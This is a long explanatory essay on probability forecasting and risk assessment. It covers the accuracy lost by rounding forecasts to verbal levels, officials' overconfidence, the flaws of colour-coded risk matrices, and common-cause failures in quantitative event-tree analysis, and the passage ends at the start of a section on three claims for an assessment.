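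Now suppose the forecaster could choose only among three equal levels, and that readers take each level to mean its midpoint. The 60% falls in the middle level and becomes 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Rounding would improve the score if Assad stayed and worsen it if he left, so a single forecast doesn't show whether rounding is harmful. Over many forecasts it does. If events that this person rates at 60% happen 60% of the time, the original forecasts average 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, against 0.25 after rounding. In general, when well-calibrated forecasts of p become q, the average score is

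p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the loss from rounding. That loss is the square of the distance the forecast moved, so it is small unless rounding moves the forecast a long way.

### What rounding does to real forecasts

Friedman and colleagues applied this test to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Everyone in the sample made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The forecasters gave percentages, and the researchers later rounded each one to the midpoint of the level it fell in.

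They tried four scales. The first was the official US intelligence scale of 2015, which has seven levels of uneven width. For example, "even chance" covers 45 to 55% and "almost certain" covers 95 to 99%. The second had seven equal levels. The third had three levels, to represent the common practice of writing "low", "moderate" or "high confidence". The fourth had two levels, to represent phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that the analyst thinks something is more likely true than false.

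The table shows how much the Brier scores worsened. The researchers calculated the change for each question separately, and the figures are means across questions, with medians in brackets.

| Scale | Everyone | Untrained people working alone | Trained people working in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official seven levels | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
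| Seven equal levels | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236% (54.7%) |
| Two levels | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562% (142%) |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their mean losses are so large partly because their original error scores were so low. On a question where they scored 0.01 and the rounded forecasts scored 0.11, the loss is 1,000%, and a few such questions can dominate the mean. The median better reflects a typical question. By the median, rounding to three levels increased superforecasters' error by more than half.

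Friedman and colleagues conclude that rounding "consistently sacrifices predictive accuracy". This is true of the official scale too, where the loss is statistically reliable in every group but under 1% for most people. An organisation that uses seven well-defined levels, and whose staff forecast about as well as an average participant, therefore loses very little accuracy. If it uses green, amber and red, the loss is more than ten times as large on average, and larger still if its analysts are good. With three levels, the mean loss was about 18% for trained people in teams, the group the researchers think is most like professional analysts.

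Where the boundaries go matters as well as how many there are. Superforecasters lost 6.1% on the official seven-level scale and 40.4% on the other seven-level scale. The official scale has narrow levels at the two ends, where superforecasters put many of their forecasts. So a three-colour scale with boundaries at, say, 2% and 10% might do much better on rare hazards than one divided into equal thirds, though the study didn't test such a scale. If an engineer uses a colour only to decide when to lower a reservoir, the colour doesn't also have to serve as a forecast, because a category is enough when every probability in it calls for the same action.

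### Small probabilities

Most disasters that safety frameworks deal with are unlikely, so it matters how much is lost when low probabilities are rounded. The formula gives this loss for a well-calibrated forecast of 2%.

| Scale | What 2% becomes | How much worse the score gets |
|---|---|---|
| Official seven levels | 3% | 0.5% |
| Seven equal levels | 7.1% | 13% |
| Three equal levels | 16.7% | 110% |
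| Two equal levels | 25% | 270% |

On this measure the official scale is excellent. However, the Brier score is a poor guide to how much errors in small probabilities matter to someone who has to pay for precautions. If the chance that the hypothetical large dam fails is really 0.1% and a label leads the owner to treat it as 3%, the average Brier score rises by less than 0.001. But the owner's estimate of the expected loss rises from £50,000 to £1.5 million, so lowering the reservoir for £1 million looks worthwhile. A scale for rare disasters therefore needs divisions below 5%, even though forecasters in a tournament on world politics would lose little accuracy without them.

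The value of a precise small probability also depends heavily on who produced it, and ordinary forecasters may not be able to use such fine divisions. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% to the midpoint of that range, superforecasters' scores worsened by 32% at the median, while the median score for everyone else improved slightly. Under a second scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, that median improvement was 7.5%. Rounding probably helped ordinary forecasters because they predicted 1 or 2% too readily, and it raised those forecasts.

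The ability to make fine distinctions between probabilities seems to be partly learnable. Friedman and colleagues estimated how many levels each person could use before adding more made no detectable difference to accuracy. Superforecasters averaged about eleven. Among all forecasters, those randomly assigned to a one-hour training session could use more levels than those who weren't, and so could those randomly assigned to teams. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for forecasting skill.

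The study has three relevant limits. The researchers simulated words by rounding the forecasts instead of having people write or read them. This assumes that readers interpret each level perfectly, so the measured losses leave out the misreadings that Budescu and colleagues found. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the data include no forecasts of what will happen over several years. The scores also measure accuracy, and better accuracy doesn't always improve a decision. Friedman and colleagues accept that changing an estimate from 70% to 80% often wouldn't affect a decision, but argue that officials make so many decisions that it is bound to affect some, and nobody can tell in advance which.

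### What numbers do to the people who read them

Intelligence officials commonly worry that numbers look more scientific than they are, and so encourage leaders to take risks on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and about 1,500 people recruited online. Participants read about a possible operation, such as a raid to rescue three hostages from the Islamic State group. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported the operation and waiting for more information.

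When the description used numbers, online participants' average support for the operations fell by 0.45 points. In one group of 199 officials, numbers lowered support for the hostage raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. But the other group of officials, who read about a drone strike and aid to local forces as well as the raid, showed no significant change overall. So the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes almost entirely from one version of one scenario.

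It isn't clear why the numbers had this effect. Perhaps they made the arithmetic easier. A reader can multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid has only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, while "likely" and "very likely" together suggest better odds. Or the numbers may have implied a greater risk than the words did. The numerical version gave a 35% chance of harming civilians, where the verbal one called this "unlikely". An earlier review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser use elsewhere in their paper, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. If the officials read it that way, the two groups were judging raids with quite different risks to civilians.

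The second explanation would weaken the finding about caution but strengthen the case against unexplained words, because an analyst who meant 35% and wrote "unlikely" would have made the raid seem safer than it was. Under either explanation, the experiment is evidence against the claim that numbers make leaders act rashly. It doesn't show that the extra caution was wise, since delay can be fatal for hostages.

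### What numbers do to the people who produce them

The same researchers found that people who had to estimate probabilities themselves did worse with percentages than with words. In a second experiment, 208 of the officials and about 1,560 people online judged 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or the seven phrases of an earlier US intelligence scale. To compare the two fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values for each question. Brier scores were 14% worse with percentages than with words among the officials, and 11% worse among the people online.

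People who used percentages gave extreme answers more often. Officials' answers were on average 26 points away from 50% when they used numbers, against 19 points when they used words. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weakest judges. Without the worst quarter of participants, the gap in scores among officials shrank to 5%, and among officials who scored better than the median it was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap also depends on the values assigned to the words, since it fell to 6% among officials when the researchers used Mosteller and Youtz's values instead.

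This is a drawback of asking for numbers, and it fits the tournament's result for small probabilities. Someone who feels fairly sure that a dam is safe may write "1%" without much thought, whereas a form whose lowest box is "remote" (0 to 14% on that scale) prevents such an extreme claim. However, this protection is accidental, and good judges would do better without it.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports serious overconfidence among 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, surveyed at four military colleges. They made over 60,000 judgements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were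 wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

The statements these officials thought more probable were true more often, but the officials were so overconfident that 68% of them would have had a better Brier score by answering 50% to every question. Calibration this poor can easily reverse a decision. If an owner would act at any probability above 20%, and events that the engineers rate at 10% actually happen 32% of the time, the owner will do nothing when action is worthwhile.

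Friedman gave some officials the seven phrases instead of percentages, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. He concludes that the overconfidence doesn't depend on the format. That seems right for the top of the scale, but the results at the bottom are more encouraging. Statements that officials called "remote" were true 12% of the time, just inside the range that the phrase covers. Such a broad label is hard to get badly wrong, but its breadth also means that an owner can't learn much from it.

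Friedman also tested a quick remedy. Before the survey, a random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. An organisation that wants useful estimates would need to do more, such as regularly scoring its staff's judgements and showing them the results.

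Another remedy is to ask the question both ways round. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions the totals averaged 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement is true than why it is false, so a safety team that asks only "how likely is it that the dam will hold?" will probably get too high an estimate.

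The survey measured quick intuitions, and officials who spend weeks on a report might do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. So his figures are best taken as a warning about numbers that people produce quickly and never check. Estimates from engineering models have different sources of error.

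### Saying how firm an estimate is

People often round a probability or replace it with a word to admit that they are guessing, writing "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead of "12%". Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this throws away information without telling the reader how uncertain the estimate is. He proposes keeping the best guess and adding its resilience, meaning how much it would probably change with more work. For example, a forecaster could give a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year and add that another five hours of research would probably move the figure by about 6 points.

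The extra statement helps a dam owner decide whether to pay for another survey, which is worth buying only if it could change the decision. If the engineers put the large dam's chance of failure at 5%, the owner needs to know whether more work could bring the estimate below the 2% threshold. The owner can't learn that from the word "unlikely" or from "5%" alone.

US intelligence reports are supposed to make the same distinction by stating confidence separately from probability. For example, one can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Friedman and colleagues find that analysts often conflate the two. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election attached "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" to its main judgements but used none of the probability phrases defined in its glossary. Readers can't tell whether "moderate confidence"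 means that the claim is only fairly likely or that the evidence for it is weak. Lewis's version avoids this ambiguity because its second statement is about how far the first might change.

Lewis also responds to the objection that small differences in a guess are meaningless. He argues that failing to detect a loss from rounding doesn't show that there is none, especially for ordinary forecasters, whose scores are noisy. He adds that small errors build up when people multiply estimates together. Rounding 12% to 10%, for example, makes every figure later multiplied from it a sixth too low. His argument is persuasive as long as the original estimates contain some information and no consistent bias. He also claims that rounding should never reliably improve accuracy, but the tournament data seem to contradict this, since rounding did improve ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates at the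 median. It would be better to correct those forecasters' overconfidence directly, by training them or adjusting their numbers, because rounding moves good estimates as well as bad ones.

A more serious difficulty is that people who are overconfident about the world may also be overconfident about their own estimates. An engineer who says "1%, and I don't expect that to change" could be wrong about both the risk and how much the estimate will change. Lewis points out that many claims of the second kind can be checked later, for example by doing the extra five hours of work and seeing how far the estimate moves. This works even for a dam that never fails, whereas checking the 1% itself would take centuries.

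Lewis doesn't recommend the method for everything, and thinks someone going into town can just say they will be back in a quarter of an hour. For a report with many readers, Budescu (2016) suggested a simpler method to the IPCC. Authors would keep the standard word with its numerical range, but could narrow the range when the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65–75%)". A safety framework could do the same with its colours. "Amber (2–4%)" and "amber (2–10%)" would trigger the same response, but the wider range would also show the owner that another survey might help to decide which dam to repair first.

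## Do risk matrices put risks in the right order?

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and categories of severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or word for a level of risk. A manager picks a likelihood and a severity and reads the rating from the cell where they meet, without multiplying anything. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists terrorism analysis, road building and climate change among the fields that use them. A search for the term in one oil-industry database matched 407 papers since 2000, according to an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE).

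Unlike a single label, a risk matrix seems to let people compare dangers that differ in both likelihood and severity, such as the failures of a small dam and a large one, without estimating likelihood or severity numerically. That is why matrices matter to the dispute over whether structure is enough.

### Building and reading a matrix

The designer first divides each side of the matrix into categories. The UK's National Risk Register, a government list of dangers to the country, has five for likelihood: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25% and over 25%. It also has five levels of impact, which are ranked but have no fixed distance between them. The designer then colours the cells, usually with green in the corner where both categories are lowest, red in the opposite corner and yellow in between.

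To use the grid, an assessor describes a particular accident, chooses its two categories and notes the colour of the cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires the entry to be an accident rather than a hazard, such as a flood in the town below a dam rather than the water behind it. In workplace safety, according to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, green generally means tolerable and red means intolerable. Yellow means that staff should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable before anyone decides whether to tolerate it.

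A matrix puts risks in the right order if those with more urgent colours also have larger expected losses. Expected loss is the usual standard and the one Cox applies, though an organisation that especially fears catastrophes might want a different order.

### Why colours can't follow expected loss

On a grid where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, all the risks with an expected loss of, say, 0.25 lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because the more severe an accident is, the less likely it must be for the expected loss to stay the same. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve, and some risks will fall on the wrong side of an edge.

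Cox therefore asked what a designer could still achieve, and set three modest conditions. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, describes them.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak consistency | Every red risk has a larger expected loss than every green one |
| Betweenness | A risk that grows in both likelihood and severity can't go straight from green to red |
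| Consistent colouring | Equal risks have the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned |

Weak consistency already excludes many designs, because a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose two such cells meet at a severity of 0.5 and both cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. A green risk with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.29, but a red one with severity 0.51 and likelihood 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.20. Red can't appear in the bottom row either, because that row contains likelihoods close to zero, so even its most severe cell includes risks with almost no expected loss.

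Together, the three conditions allow only one way to colour a three-by-three grid with three colours. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four grid also has only one permitted colouring, with seven green cells, four red and five yellow.

Even these colourings put some pairs of risks in the wrong order. If the three-by-three grid has equal divisions, its green bottom row includes a 30% chance of the worst possible loss, which is an expected loss of 0.3, while the yellow cell in the middle includes risks with an expected loss of only about 0.12. The conditions guarantee only that every red risk is greater than every green one.

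The rule against red in the bottom row depends on a likelihood scale that starts at zero, as the UK register's does with its lowest category, "under 0.2%". If the lowest category started at one in a million and each severity level were ten times the one before, a rare catastrophe could be a greater risk than any frequent nuisance in the green corner, and red might be the right colour for it. But when a cell spans a factor of ten in both likelihood and severity, the risks in it can differ by up to a hundredfold.

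### How often the order is wrong

Cox found that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix will seldom show clearly and correctly which is greater. It might do so for fewer than one pair in ten. If risks are spread evenly over the permitted three-by-three grid, about 12% of pairs contain one red and one green risk. Every other pair either shares a colour or includes a yellow risk, so the colours don't reliably show which risk is greater.

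A pair without a guarantee can still come out in the right order, so Cox's figure doesn't mean that matrices get 90% of comparisons wrong. The simplest grid has two categories on each axis, divided at 0.5. A risk is rated high if both its categories are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If risks are spread evenly over this grid and ties are settled by coin toss, the ratings put about 76% of random pairs in the right order, which is quite good for such a crude tool.

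The result is very different when more severe accidents are less likely. In Cox's best-known example, each risk's likelihood equals a constant minus its severity. With a constant of 0.75, the two-by-two grid gives these ratings.

| Severity | Likelihood | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
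| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every low risk on the line has an expected loss of at least 0.125, and every medium risk has a smaller one. This is because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and the low cell contains the pairs closest to equal. A manager who deals with medium risks before low ones will therefore always deal with the smaller risks first. If the risks are spread evenly along the line, the matrix with a coin toss to break ties puts only 28% of random pairs in the right order, and all of those are ties. Tossing a coin for every pair would get 50% right, which is what Cox means by calling matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

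A negative correlation doesn't always do this. If the constant is 1.25 instead of 0.75, likelihood still falls by exactly as much as severity rises, but the risks whose likelihood and severity are closest to equal now fall in the high cell. Every high risk is then larger than every medium one, and the matrix orders 72% of pairs of risks correctly. So whether a matrix orders risks badly depends on where they lie relative to the cell boundaries, not only on whether severe accidents are rarer.

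### A test on infections from blood transfusions

Severe accidents are usually rarer, partly because people work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for Cox's problem in real data. They considered drinking water, where health authorities often use matrices, but decided that the monitoring data were of little use for estimating illness and instead chose twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood.

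The frequencies came mostly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996. They ranged from under one in a million for HTLV, a virus that can cause leukaemia, to 90% for the Epstein-Barr virus. The researchers judged the severities themselves, using criteria from the UK's National Health Service, and gave them values from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), so the conditions for Cox's problem seemed to be met.

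Yet the colours were in the right order. The two infections in yellow had calculated risks of 40 and 90, and the ten in green ranged from about 0.003 to 3. The thousandfold range within green confirms the complaint about poor resolution. Of the 66 possible pairs of infections, 46 shared a colour, so the matrix did not show which infection in those pairs was riskier.

Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four invented infections, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated yellow with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, well below the largest risk rated green. This is decent evidence that reversals can happen with realistic figures, but the study found none between two real infections.

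The calculated risks also depend on the severity values. The researchers rated HIV a thousand times as severe as the Epstein-Barr virus, but HIV was about a million times rarer, so the calculated risk from Epstein-Barr was 900 times as great. Someone who thinks the gap in severity is far larger would rank the infections differently and disagree about which colours were wrong.

### The fuel leak

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) works through Cox's other well-known example, which uses a matrix from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk because the severity of each spill is negligible, while the second is rated a high risk because the severity is marginal or even critical.

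Over the 168 hours in a week, the small leak releases 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds. If environmental damage depends on the total amount of fuel, the leak with the lower rating is more than five times as bad.

The mistake begins with the frequency scale, whose top category includes both one spill a week and 840 spills a week, so only the size of each spill affects the rating. More categories at the top of the scale could have prevented this reversal. They wouldn't remove the general problem with cell edges, but an organisation can catch the worst cases by checking how wide a range its open-ended categories cover.

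### Adding and multiplying ranks

Many organisations number their likelihood and severity categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. These numbers are only ranks, like the Bureau of Reclamation's emergency levels, so the score isn't an estimate of risk, even though it looks like one. Krisper points out that few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but that it seems reasonable once numbers replace the words.

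The choice of numbers can determine which risk ranks first. Suppose one accident has likelihood level 2 and severity level 3, and another has likelihood level 1 and severity level 5.

| Method | First accident | Second accident | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 5 | First |
| Add the same levels | 5 | 6 | Second |
| Multiply levels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 8 | 16 | Second |

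An ordinal scale records only the order of the levels, and both numberings keep that order, so the scale gives no reason to prefer either result. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds the two levels in an example and remarks that multiplying them would give the same priorities, but the table shows that the priorities sometimes differ.

Adding likelihood and severity ranks makes sense if each step up either scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. For example, if each level on both scales is five times the one below, moving up one level of likelihood and down one of severity keeps the sum of the ranks the same and the expected loss roughly the same. But the designer needs at least rough figures for the levels to know that the scales work this way, so they are no longer merely ordinal.

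Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies a fault's severity score by scores for other factors, including how hard the fault is to detect. The severity scale puts annoyances, lost functions and threats to safety on a single range from 1 to 10, although nobody has established how many annoyances equal one threat to safety. A fault that is easier to detect can also get a much lower total even though it would do just as much harm.

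### What readers make of a matrix

A matrix with sensible colours could still fail if people misunderstand it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two experiments at the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre with members of the British public. Participants read about hypothetical floods and answered 18 questions about comparing risks, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced the most. The categories came from the National Risk Register, where each likelihood range is five times the previous one.

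In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices. People averaged 7.6 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They did slightly better than with the text, averaging 7.75, when the matrix's cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, but square cells made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the scales. One group saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.6 for the first group and 10.4 for the second. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the second group could answer from the labels, but a substantial gain remained when the researchers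 excluded those questions.

The numbers helped much more than the grid did. People who read a text with the fivefold numbers and a separate key scored 10.9, while people who had the standard matrix with levels 1 to 5 and the same kind of key scored 7.6. On a wider score that included easier questions, such as reading off a risk's likelihood, matrices beat text by about one mark out of 24. So a grid probably makes information easier to find, but people need figures that show the size of the steps to compare risks well.

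Most participants rarely or never used matrices. In the first experiment, the format made no detectable difference to those who used them more often, although there may have been too few of these participants to detect one. Professional risk managers might therefore gain less from the new labels. Even so, an average of 10.4 out of 18 isn't impressive for a tool meant to help people compare risks.

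Colours can also distort decisions about what to fix. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, report that people preferred reductions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that this bias was strongest in people who were good with numbers. For example, if yellow covered likelihoods from 5 to 25% and green everything below, reducing a risk from 24% to 6% would leave it yellow, whereas a reduction one-ninth as large, from 6% to 4%, would turn it green. The evidence for this bias is preliminary. The published paper, by Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), as quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, cautions that the effect didn't appear consistently across different levels of impact.

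### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot, a practitioner who also promotes his own risk software, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks they matter less in practice. He says matrices get people talking, keep workshops on track and direct attention to the most serious risks. In his view, any risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. He also argues that managers should decide how to spend money, not leave the decision to a matrix. In another article, he objects that critics pick badly designed examples and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid.

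The objection about two-by-two grids is partly right, since Cox's line of risks would produce fewer ties and probably fewer reversals on a finer grid. But the fuel leak example comes from a real military standard, and the problem at cell edges affects grids of any size.

Talbot's hypothetical example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen shows how discussion might help. The assessors first rate the risk of a minor injury as very low, then raise it to low after reading old incident reports and finding that people have slipped more than seven times in ten years. The improvement comes from checking the records rather than from the grid, though having to choose a likelihood category gives the assessors a reason to check. Talbot also notes that the pipe is worth repairing despite its low rating, because a plumber costs so little. A matrix leaves out the cost of remedies, so it can't show which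 risks are cheap to fix.

Defenders also value matrices for screening. The Ministry of Defence suggests using one to decide which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. Weak consistency gives this some support, because it ensures that nobody drops a green risk while treating a smaller red one, but it doesn't ensure that green risks are small enough to drop. An organisation can check this by multiplying the highest likelihood in each green cell by the highest severity in that cell. On the three-by-three grid with equal divisions, this gives a third of the worst possible loss for the bottom right cell, which is too much to ignore.

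Screening can also miss risks that are small individually but large together. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning from the international standard on risk assessment that users can't add up ratings, so no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. A dam owner with two hundred green risks and one red one can't tell from the colours whether the green risks together are larger than the red one.

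There is evidence that risk matrices don't produce consistent priorities. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that different assessors could give the same hazard in public leisure or travel vastly different ratings. The ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if the risks and categories have precise definitions, but Ball and Watt trace the differences to people's beliefs and world views, which better definitions wouldn't remove. People may disagree more in this way about playgrounds and holidays than about machinery, but the finding is a serious problem for anyone who uses a matrix to make ratings objective.

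If assessors disagree that much, the discussion may be worth more than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues take a similar view. They would keep matrices to start conversations about what could go wrong, and want the results to "inform, but not drive" decisions. This is sensible advice, but following it means losing the main attraction of a matrix, which is that staff can act on the colour.

Nobody has good evidence that risk matrices improve decisions. Cox wrote in 2008 that little research had tested this rigorously, and in 2021 Sutherland and colleagues still found almost no experiments on how people use matrices. Their own experiments tested comprehension, mostly by comparing matrices with a short text. Testing actual choices is quite feasible. In *Decision making with risk-based weather warnings*, participants saw warnings in different formats, including the coloured matrix that Britain's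 Met Office uses, and chose whether to pay for protection from a storm. But comparing warning formats can't show whether an organisation manages its hazards better with a matrix than with a plain list and a good discussion. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for matrices rests mainly on practitioners' experience.

### Labels and combinations of labels

Some of these faults would remain if an organisation used a single label. Any category hides differences between the risks inside it, and people can disagree about any category that depends on judgement. Krisper gives the example of a car-industry safety standard that distinguishes situations that arise "a few times a year" from those that arise "once a month or more often", without a clear border between them. Choosing the lower rank in a borderline case can halve the work of developing a product. People may also care too much about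 crossing the boundary of a single label, as they seem to with the colours of a matrix.

A single likelihood label can fail to separate two risks, but it can't put them in the wrong order if staff classify them correctly. If green means a likelihood below 2% and amber means 2% or more, every amber risk is more likely than every green one. The reversals Cox describes, the results worse than chance and the confusion over multiplying ranks appear only when someone combines two labels into a third.

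Cox's results are therefore a strong argument against risk matrices, a common kind of structure, but not against a trigger that depends on a single measurement. The engineers at the hypothetical dam with a painted line on its gauge can't make this mistake, because they have no second category to combine with the first.

An organisation that needs to combine likelihood and severity can avoid most reversals by multiplying them before it assigns a colour. For instance, it could rate every dam with an expected loss between £1 million and £5 million as amber. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a partial version of this in Alberta, Canada, where water suppliers score frequency and consequence numerically in their safety plans, and the product determines where a risk goes on the matrix. Staff still see a coloured grid, but how well it ranks the risks now depends on how good the numbers are.

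## How far can the numbers in quantitative risk assessment be trusted?

Good numbers are hardest to get for accidents that have never happened. If a chemical plant has never had an explosion, its owner can't estimate the probability of one from past explosions, so engineers usually use quantitative risk assessment to calculate it from the probabilities of smaller events.

### A small event tree

A hypothetical plant pumps liquid ammonia, which turns into a toxic gas if it escapes. One of its pipes has a 0.01 chance of breaking in any year. If it breaks, the main valve should close and stop the leak, and if that valve sticks, a backup valve should close instead. Each valve sticks one time in a hundred. An event tree splits into branches at each valve, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch.

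| Main valve | Backup valve | Result | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes (0.99) | Not needed | Small leak | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Sticks (0.01) | Closes (0.99) | Larger leak | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 |
| Sticks (0.01) | Sticks (0.01) | Major release | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 |

The one-in-a-million figure for a major release is right only if the backup valve is no more likely to stick when the main valve has stuck. Suppose one technician services both valves, and a tenth of each valve's failures come from mistakes that disable both. The chance that both stick is then about 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.00108, instead of 0.0001. This raises the probability of a major release to about 11 in a million a year. Each valve still sticks one time in a hundred, so nobody would notice the problem from the valves' separate records.

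Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The error grows as the plant adds barriers. A third valve of the same kind would seem to make a major release a hundred times less likely, at one in 100 million. If the technician's mistakes disable that valve too, the true figure stays at about 10 in a million, and the calculated figure is a thousand times too low.

Mistakes like this occur in real assessments. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, describe an estimate of 1 in 10⁷² for the failure of a mechanical containment system, which assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. Twelve bolts with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each would give that number. In their experience, mishandled dependence between events is the most common flaw in probability calculations. They also cite a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports that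 positively identified common-cause failures in 11% of them.

The safety consultant Keith Miller argues in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018) that the barriers on one site can share many causes of failure, including the permit system, the maintenance policy, the budget, the weather and the incompetence of a single technician. An analyst can add a shared cause to the tree once somebody has thought of it, but then has to estimate how often it causes failures, and few plants have records of that.

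### Why the result is hard to check

Forty years without a major release at a plant would be very weak evidence that its annual risk is one in a million. A plant with that risk has a 99.996% chance of going forty years without one, but a plant with an annual risk of one in a thousand still has a 96% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the annual probability is below one in a million, an industry would need about three million plant-years without a major release, such as a thousand identical plants running for three thousand years.

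An accident would be much better evidence, because it is nearly a thousand times as likely at the riskier plant. So experience can hardly ever confirm that an estimate is good, although it can show that one is very bad.

The individual inputs to the calculation are easier to check, since events such as a valve sticking happen often enough to count. But even these inputs can rest on very little data. According to Miller, the leak databases used in the process industries record many small leaks and almost no large ones, so analysts fit a curve to the small leaks and extend it to large ones. Miller compares this to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold, because small leaks mostly come from worn seals and badly fitted connections, while the disasters came from other causes, such as brittle metal, design errors and badly managed repairs.

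If an industry has recorded only one large rupture of some component, the standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number of such ruptures over the same period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Miller has nonetheless seen frequencies quoted to four significant figures for ruptures on which there may be no data.

Averages can also mislead, even when analysts give ranges. If brittle fracture can happen at only 1% of plants, averaging its rate over all plants understates the rate at those plants a hundredfold. The owner of such a plant would do better to find out what metal the pipes are made of than to use the industry's average rate.

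### Three claims for an assessment

Because outcomes are so uninformative, researchers have to test the method in other ways. Rae, McDermid and Alexander (2012), in *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment*, looked at how engineers and regulators use these assessments and worked out what would have to be true for that use to make sense. They concluded that these conditions were testable, but that good evidence on them wasn't available.

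Their 2014 paper separates three claims. The strongest is that the total is accurate enough to support correct decisions. A more modest claim is that an assessment improves safety more for its cost than a similar analysis without numbers would. The weakest is that an assessment does some good.

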